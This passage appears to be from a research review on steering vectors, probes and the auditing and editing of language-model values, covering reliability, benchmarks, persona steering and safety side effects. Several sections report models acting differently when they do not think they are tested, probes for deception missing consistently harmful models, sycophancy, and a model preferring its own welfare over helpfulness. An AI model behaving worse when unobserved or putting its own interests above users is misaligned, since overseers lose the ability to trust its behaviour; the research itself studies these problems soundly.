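A vector can also fail because it points along a feature that can be read from the model's activations but doesn't affect the choice. The direction for language is readable and does affect the output. At layer 18 of Qwen3.5-2B, adding the direction that best separated English from Chinese made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. Control was still uneven on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen, where 82.5% of attempts to steer from Chinese to English succeeded without garbling the text, but only 6.6% of attempts to steer from English to Chinese did.

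Successfully steering a model along a direction doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compare an edit that the model computes from with steering that seems to work differently.

The researchers trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the activations without changing the written text. If the model uses the stored bit, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the edit supplied a state that the model applied moves to, rather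 than just a fixed answer.

The steering experiments used ordinary word tasks, with a Qwen model changing verbs from present to past tense and a Llama model translating English into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten worked examples. In a shuffled version, the answers no longer matched the questions, so the task could not be identified from the examples. The researchers tried to restore the right answer by changing the activation at the last token. For comparison, they replaced that activation with the one from the unshuffled prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer.

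| Intervention at one layer | Effect on Qwen | Effect on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the activation with the one from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the steering vector, scaled to the natural difference between the prompts | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |

The percentages are shares of the reference effect. At full strength, the vectors were 77 times as long as the natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so steering did not work by recreating the model's normal activation at that point. In Llama, other vectors of the same length had little effect or the opposite effect. In Qwen, three vectors built for other purposes or in other ways worked at least as well as the intended one, but a random vector did worse.

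These are only two tasks, chosen because steering worked well on them, and the normal signal may be spread over several tokens or layers. But the result resembles the one for Gemma's preference direction, where a push much larger than the usual activity decided the choice, while removing the direction changed almost nothing. A useful standard for such cases, from Shih and colleagues, is whether later steps treat the edited value according to its meaning. Among the preference experiments, Berg and Kaiser's comes closest to meeting this standard, because pleasant steering had opposite effects on which zone the models would choose and which they would avoid. The pain vector failed the equivalent test with the harmful button.

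Agreement with users is another example of a behaviour that is easier to detect than to control. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a linear classifier can separate agreeing to please the user from agreeing because the user is right, but steering along a direction built from both kinds together did not seem to affect one more than the other. Similarly, in the attempt to remove self-preference, vectors that mixed the bias with the choice itself reversed sound judgements as well as biased ones.

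### Which vectors work reliably

Steering can work on average and still have the opposite effect on some examples. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama-2-7B (released in 2023) on 36 sets of questions about personality and behaviour. Steering raised the average log-odds of the intended answer but lowered them for about a third of individual questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across sets. This conflicts with the idea that steering shifts the log-odds equally for every input. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages, so its good fit doesn't rule out much less regular effects on individual questions.

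Braun found two properties of the training data that predict how reliable steering is. First, steering is more reliable when the differences between pairs of activations point in similar directions. A difference-of-means vector is the average of these differences, and it describes them poorly when their directions vary widely. For example, the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) have an average of (1, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.98 with it. The differences (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1) have an average of (0.2, 0), and each has a cosine of only 0.20 with it. In Im and Li's argument for the difference of means, the scatter around the average is the error that no fixed vector can remove.

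The other property is separation along the vector, measured by

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((variance₊ + variance₋)/2),

where the means and variances are those of the two groups' positions along the vector. A high d′ means that the groups hardly overlap. For the behaviours that were hard to steer, the groups overlapped heavily along the difference of means, yet a trained classifier could still find a direction that separated them. These behaviours were therefore readable without being easy to control.

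Changing the prompts used to build the vectors did not solve the problem. Braun compared seven kinds of prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. Vectors built from different prompts for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07, which is nearly perpendicular, to 0.86. On average they still worked about equally well, and they mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours. This suggests the difficulty lies more in how the model represents a behaviour than in the choice of prompts. The evidence comes from one old model and one method, and Braun counted any drop in the log-odds, however small, as an effect in the wrong direction.

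For most of the preference vectors, no one has tested whether either property predicts how much control they give, though both could be computed from activations already recorded. Gemma's preference direction must be unusually reliable, since an average of 0.99 leaves almost no room for choices that move the wrong way. A vector with an average effect of a few points could be weak on every choice, or strong on some and counterproductive on others.

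### Choosing where to steer by cause and effect

If readable signals are a poor guide, one remedy is to select parts of the network by what they do. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, do this for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They start from two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a request to answer in prose or in verse, and the model's answers to each. They run the model on the prose prompt, replace the output of one head with its output from the verse prompt, and compute

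score = log P(verse answer) − log P(prose answer).

A head with a high score pushes the whole answer towards verse, not just one word. The researchers rank all heads by this score and steer only the highest-scoring ones.

This method of choosing attention heads was compared with others on three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters and three targets: refusing requests, criticising the user's work more freely, and writing verse. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the target, relevance and fluency.

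| How the heads were chosen | Average success |
|---|---|
| Effect of replacing their output | 40% |
| Faster approximation of that effect | 40% |
| Accuracy of a probe | 34% |
| At random | 27% |
| Effect of switching them off | 26% |

Choosing heads by causal effect helped, but the advantage over probes was modest. The averages cover 120 combinations of strength and number of heads, many of them poor. With the best settings, steering at most 5% of heads succeeded at least 80% of the time in all but one case. Switching heads off to see which ones mattered was the worst way to choose them. A head whose removal affects a behaviour may still be unable to produce it. The reverse also happens, since Gemma's preference direction can produce a choice that doesn't depend on it.

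On some models and targets, steering all heads at once worked as well as steering selected ones, and for criticism even a random 3% of heads gave complete success on the original prompts. On new datasets, success fell to 10–30% for criticism and varied from 20% to 80% for verse. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest that careful selection may matter more for narrower targets or several at once. Most attempts to edit a single preference would have a narrower target, but the study didn't test any. *Steering at the Source* (2026) also favours narrow interventions, because it found that three heads in a single layer controlled the persona in each of two smaller models.

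### Benchmarks since 2025

Steering methods are hard to compare across papers because each paper uses its own targets and scores. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) was an early attempt at a common test. It used 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The models were asked to follow ordinary instructions while a steering method worked a concept into the answer. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept, the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, while 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

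Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features were not competitive, but a new trained vector came close to the leading methods. The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting a concept but not for steering, which also suggests that the two tasks need different directions.

Later work has narrowed the gap. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained interventions to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations, and they beat prompting on two parts of the benchmark. On the smaller model, the gain came with a noticeable loss of relevance. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines after all. Its method has an advantage over a fixed prompt, because it tries 20 strengths for each feature and keeps the best. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the benchmark's concepts, which come from SAE labels and are often very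 fine-grained, and calls for tests at several levels of generality. Yang and colleagues have since extended the comparison to more side effects.

A model scores well on these benchmarks by mentioning a concept, but it can mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer without preferring it to anything. The individual experiments remain the best evidence of control over choices. The table converts their effects to utility units where the choice probabilities are known. These values are approximate, and probably too low where an effect is averaged over very different choices.

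| Choice and model | Source of the vector or change | Effect | Evidence of necessity | Spillover | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, Gemma-3-27B | probe for utility | 1% to 99% (4.65 units) | against: 98–99% of choices survive removal | manner and refusals in open answers | six prompted characters, 5% to 95% (3.3 units) |
| Tasks, Qwen-3.5-122B | probe for utility | swing of 6 points (about 0.15 units) | none reported | more refusals | no clear effect to transfer |
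| Gambles, Gemma-2-9B | the model's answers about gambles | both directions, size unclear | none reported | possibly moral judgements | risk ratings, but at other layers |
| Risk games, four models of 7–8B | the model's own choices | median of 42 standard deviations of random effects | none reported | little on questionnaires | 7% of the effect in a second game |
| Money now or later, Qwen3-32B | long-term and short-term answers | 36% to 80% (1.2 units) | none reported | quality of travel plans | tested mainly across delays |
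| Gifts, Llama-3.1-8B | SAE features for "generous" and "selfish" | 3% to 43% of the budget sent in the Trust Game | partial: replacing some features closed 38% of the gap between prompts | unclear for risk and patience | several other money games |
| Points or pleasure, Gemma-2-9B | pleasure minus pain | 42% to 90% (1.5 units) | weak: removal had little effect | none reported | reversed at a nearby layer |
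| Approval, Qwen2.5-14B | main component of value judgements | strong, but not given as choice probabilities | none reported | large changes in factual answers | similar false arguments in eight models |
| Climate values in text, Llama-3.2-3B | persona differences, corrected for overlap | target emphasised more in 57% of comparisons | none reported | other values emphasised less | other sets of values, weaker on a larger model |
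| Own or another's summary, Llama-3.1-8B | unbiased minus biased judgements | 97% of unjustified choices reversed | none reported | 87% of justified choices reversed | no separate test set described |
| Policy and other outcomes, Llama-3.1-8B | fine-tuning on simulated votes | agreement up from 73% to 91% | not applicable | no scores given | new pairs of familiar outcomes |

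## What partial control allows in auditing and editing values

Auditing a model's values means finding out what it favours and what its choices depend on. Editing means changing one of those values without changing the others. A vector with many side effects can still be useful for auditing, as long as it reveals something true about the model. Someone editing a value doesn't need a full explanation but has to know what else the edit changes.

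### What each kind of evidence shows

| Evidence | What an auditor can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts choices on new options | the activations carry information about the preference, in contexts like those tested | whether the model uses that information |
| Steering changes choices and random vectors don't | the push is enough to produce the choice | what the model favours without the push, and how it normally chooses |
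| Steering doesn't change choices | this vector gives little control at these layers and strengths | whether the model has the preference |
| Removing a direction doesn't change choices | the model can choose without that direction | whether it normally uses the direction, and what takes over |

Even successful steering is weak evidence of what a model values. Steering made Gemma-3-27B pick harmful tasks that it ordinarily avoids, so an auditor who saw only the steered choices would get its preferences backwards. Auditors have to infer what a model favours from its unsteered choices, which steering can then help to explain.

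Steering can fail even when a preference is present. Qwen-3.5-122B chose between tasks consistently enough for a probe to predict its utilities very well, yet it hardly responded to steering. The layer, direction or strength may be wrong, or the model may already score near the maximum for the trait. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering towards dependability raised a model's score for that trait by 0.2 points, and steering towards calm raised its calmness score by 0.5, because both scores were already close to the maximum. Steering towards carelessness raised the carelessness score by 81 points. Anyone who took a failed steer as a sign that the trait was absent would wrongly conclude that the model was careless by nature and not at all dependable.

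Failing to detect an internal signal for a preference is more informative if the same method has worked on known cases. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has such a signal. If the method detects these signals 20% of the time and never gives a false alarm, a failure lowers that chance to 44%. With a 90% detection rate, a failure lowers it to 9%. Auditors could estimate the detection rate by training known preferences into several models and checking how often steering works.

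Removing a direction can also have a large effect that the measurement misses. Suppose a model prefers one task to another with log-odds of 4, which is a 98% chance of choosing it, and the direction under study contributes half of those log-odds. Removing the direction lowers the log-odds to 2, an 88% chance. An auditor who compares the most common of three answers before and after, as Gilg and colleagues did, would see a change on only about 4% of such pairs, although the preference is half as strong. Comparing choice probabilities would reveal the difference.

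For the same reason, deleting one direction doesn't show that a preference is gone. After Gilg and colleagues removed Gemma's preference direction from recorded activations, new probes could still predict the model's utilities within familiar topics. To show convincingly that a preference has been removed, an auditor would need to find that the model has become indifferent between the options in new pairs and that a newly trained probe can no longer recover the old ranking.

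### Readings that change with the conversation

A probe may also stop meaning what it meant when researchers fitted it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this with a probe for factual truth in Gemma-3-27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each possible answer already filled in, and fitted a classifier to its activations at the answer. They then measured how well the classifier separated true answers from false ones by

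margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)],

where φ is the classifier's log-odds that an answer is factual. A question whose true answer scores 2 and whose false answer scores −1 adds 3 to the margin. If the scores change to −0.5 and 1, the question subtracts 1.5.

The first classifier scored false answers as more factual than true ones when the prompt declared an "opposite day" and gave examples of reversed answers. The researchers suspected that the classifier was tracking which answer the model was supposed to give, so they added opposite-day prompts to its training data to make it more robust. Longer conversations still reversed it. The researchers replayed a published conversation about whether the model is conscious, and another in which the model praises the power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, false answers to questions about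 those subjects scored higher than true ones, while the margin between true and false answers to unrelated questions stayed roughly the same.

The model's own answers changed too. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras and from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about its consciousness, but only from 99% to 95% on general science questions. The classifier's labels therefore reflected a real change in the model. This makes the classifier a poor lie detector, because it can label a falsehood as factual just when the model has started to assert it.

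Some of this sensitivity is desirable in a preference probe, which should respond when the model's preferences change. Under Gemma's default character, the probe scored answers to harmless requests 4.52 points above answers to harmful ones. Under the evil character, it scored the harmful answers 1.15 points higher. Both readings may be right, but each applies only to its own character, so an auditor can't tell from a low score for harmful tasks at the start of a conversation what the model will favour a hundred messages later. Gilg and colleagues raise the same concern about deception probes, which researchers train on a limited set of characters and may then use on quite different ones.

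It's hard to say how common such reversals are, because Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, several of them deliberately strange. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, so it may be a bigger problem in more capable models.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that probes for deception can miss a model that consistently treats its harmful behaviour as good, because they detect internal conflict rather than bad values. The evidence comes from experiments with small models on one artificial task. A preference probe might do better, since it would not rely on conflict, but the experiments didn't include one.

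### Changing the prompt instead of the activations

An auditor can also make the smallest possible change to the prompt instead of editing activations. If changing one sentence changes the choice, the choice depends on something in that sentence. This method works on models whose weights are private, and it only puts the model in states that text can produce. Examples include the one-sentence changes to biographies in the Gemma study and the addition of the word "selfish" to Llama's prompt in the Dictator Game.

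Lampinen and colleagues made several larger changes of this kind to find out why their readings reversed. Gemma hadn't written the conversations they replayed, so they repeated the one about consciousness with Gemma's own replies. The readings changed in much the same way, which suggests it doesn't matter who wrote the words. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. They changed much less when the text was a science-fiction story about a conscious language model. The researchers also added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation, with the model criticising its earlier answers, and the readings moved partway back.

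These results fit the researchers' explanation that the readings follow the role the model is playing, but the stories also differ from the conversations in other ways. A tighter test would give the model the same transcript twice, once as its own conversation and once as a passage from a novel.

Changing the prompt shows which part of a situation matters but not how the model processes it. Even a small change can alter several things at once, such as the tone of a request and how plausible it is. Combining prompt changes with a probe gives better evidence. An auditor can make many small changes to the prompt, record the probe's reading and the model's choice each time, and check whether they change together in the contexts of interest. That would directly test whether the probe is still valid in those contexts.

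### What a claim to have changed one value should show

A developer who claims to have made a model less inclined to flatter its users, without changing anything else, should first show the effect on choices that were not used to build the steering vector, choose its layer or set its strength. These should include whole topics left out of training, not just new pairs of familiar options. The developer should also report how strong the model's preferences were before the intervention.

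Developers have to measure spillover to other values separately, and small tests can't rule it out. Suppose a developer tests another value on 100 separate choices before the edit and 100 after, and the model picks each option about half the time. The difference between the two results has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so even a measured change of zero is compatible with a real change of almost 14 points in either direction. Ruling out a change of more than 3 points would take about 2,100 choices before and 2,100 after for each value, although asking the same questions both times can reduce that number. The tests should cover the values most closely related to the edited one, as well as general dispositions such as refusing requests.

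Edits can also interfere with each other. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) warns that when researchers simply add steering vectors together, one vector often distorts the effects of the others. A developer who edits a second value should therefore measure the first again.

The edit should work under other characters and late in long conversations. Steering along Gemma's preference direction worked under six prompted characters, which is good evidence that it carries over to other characters. Long conversations can reverse the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction at the token before the answer that made Gemma more likely to say yes to the test questions. Steering along it had roughly that effect with no earlier conversation, but made the model more likely to say no after the chakra conversation. The direction worked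 more consistently in the conversation about consciousness, so success in one long conversation doesn't guarantee success in another.

How long an edit should last depends on its form. A steering vector has to keep working for as long as someone applies it. A change to the weights has to survive later training, which the main experiments on trained preferences didn't test. The model should also keep its abilities. Developers often show this with a test of general knowledge, but a model can pass one while its other behaviour changes a great deal.

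### Persona vectors during training

Persona vectors are the best-developed attempt to limit unwanted changes while a model learns something else. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 as directions for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). Developers can subtract a trait's vector while the model answers. In another method, preventative steering, they add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards.

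A simple linear example shows how adding an unwanted trait during fine-tuning could help prevent it. Suppose the training data reward a shift of 2 units along the trait's vector. Ordinary fine-tuning would write the whole shift into the weights. If the researchers supply 1.5 units themselves, fine-tuning needs to write only the other 0.5 into the weights, and only that 0.5 remains when they remove the vector.

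The inventors recommended preventative steering because it preserved scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested whether steered models also still refused harmful requests in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026). They fine-tuned three models on data that teach sycophancy or hallucination, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. The table shows how much of the trait remained at strength 3, and how the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench benchmark changed from strength 0 to strength 3.

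| Model and trait | Trait remaining | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Fine-tuning without steering had raised the traits to between 89% and 100%, so preventative steering reduced them only partly, and it hardly reduced Llama's hallucination at all. In the linear example, that would mean either that the vector was too short or that the weights also learned the trait along other directions.

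Steering against hallucination also made all three models refuse far more harmful requests. This looks like an improvement, but it was an unintended side effect. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points across any set of steering strengths, and the answers stayed coherent, so the usual checks would have missed the change.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the hallucination vector affects refusal more strongly than it affects hallucination. Some of the difference comes from the percentage scale. If we treat Llama's hallucination score as a probability and assume it started at 99%, its fall to 94.6% is a shift of 1.7 in log-odds, the same as the shift when successful requests fell from 61% to 22%. On the two Qwen models, refusal would still have moved somewhat more than hallucination in log-odds.

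The steering may also have repaired damage instead of adding caution. Before steering, the models trained on hallucination data were much easier to misuse than those trained on sycophancy data, which suggests that the hallucination data had weakened refusal. Tang and colleagues raise this possibility, but they measured harmful compliance only in the fine-tuned models, so we can't tell whether steering brought refusal back to its original level or pushed it further. They also didn't report how often the models refused harmless requests, which matters because a model that refuses nearly everything would do very well on HarmBench.

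With sycophancy, the results differed by benchmark. Qwen2.5-14B showed no overall change on HarmBench and a small improvement on StrongREJECT, but its compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller shifts could be noise. Even so, a developer who ran only one of these tests could have reported that safety was unchanged, slightly better, or worse, depending on the test.

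Subtracting the vector while the model answers kept both traits below 6% in all three models, but in Llama the strongest setting for hallucination reduced coherence to 40%. The comparison with preventative steering isn't fair, because Tang and colleagues used subtraction on the original models, which already showed much less of each trait.

Researchers can also use trait directions simply to monitor a model as it trains. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) computes directions for seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy, before fine-tuning begins, then measures the model's position along each direction at every checkpoint. It chooses the layer where steering most strongly changes the model's answers while keeping them coherent. Such a monitor could detect a uniform shift in all activations, even though that shift would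 not change a preference probe's ranking. It would miss a change at right angles to all seven directions.

*VSPO* (2026) uses steering inside reinforcement learning, which is meant to make the change in behaviour more persistent. Such a method would need the same tests for spillover, since any side effects that the training reinforces could persist too.

### Where coarse control helps

A crude tool is good enough for some purposes. Ranking thousands of tasks by having a model choose between them takes many comparisons for each task, while a probe can score a task from a single pass through the model. Gilg and colleagues suggest using probes as an efficient way to measure what models value. If a probe flags a surprising preference, an auditor can check it by offering the model real choices, so a false alarm does little harm. A missed preference is more serious because auditors have no prompt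 to look for it.

Coarse interventions can also reveal behaviour that ordinary tests don't show. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic (2026) assessed evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the internal representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse when it doesn't think it is being tested, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as careful in real use. Mowshowitz thinks these explanations should be fairly easy to test. One way would be to compare requests that look equally suspicious but differ in how much they resemble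 a test.

That intervention targeted awareness of tests, not a preference. The same causal question arises for Claude Mythos 5.2, whose card reports high scores for evaluation awareness on 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A high score means that a judge model connected internal signs of awareness to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little information about the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because a judge's reading of a transcript can't replace changing the model's awareness and counting how many of its choices change.

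System cards also report tests of preferences themselves. In tests for the Claude Mythos Preview card, the model chose between improvements to its own welfare and being helpful or harmless. According to a summary, *Task Preferences*, it chose the welfare option over a minor gain in helpfulness 83% of the time, but over a minor gain in harmlessness only 12%. The contents of *Opus 4.8 Part 2* show that the card for Claude Opus 4.8 covers both task preferences and emotion activations. With both kinds of data on one model, a developer could test whether changing the activations changes the preferences.

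Relying on coarse control is hardest to justify when editing models in use, because a faulty edit affects every user until someone notices it, whereas an auditor can discard a false lead. The developer's tests may miss side effects, as testing preventative steering only with MMLU would have. The intended effect may also weaken or reverse in conversations that nobody tried. A written instruction is often about as effective as steering and is easier to inspect. Coarse edits make more sense when the target is broad, such as a general tendency to flatter, and when the developer can withdraw them quickly.

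### Why preferences matter for AI welfare

Gilg and colleagues were partly motivated by AI welfare, the question of whether things can go well or badly for an AI system in a way that matters morally. Some theories of consciousness hold that a being can have experiences that feel good or bad only if it represents things as good or bad for it. On those theories, finding such a representation in Gemma would meet one necessary condition for suffering but wouldn't be enough to establish it. The experiments also didn't test for consciousness or welfare, so the researchers don't conclude that the model feels anything. They add that a being whose welfare matters probably needs broadly consistent preferences. Because a model's preferences can change completely with the character it plays, they consider the characters more likely than the model itself to have welfare that matters.
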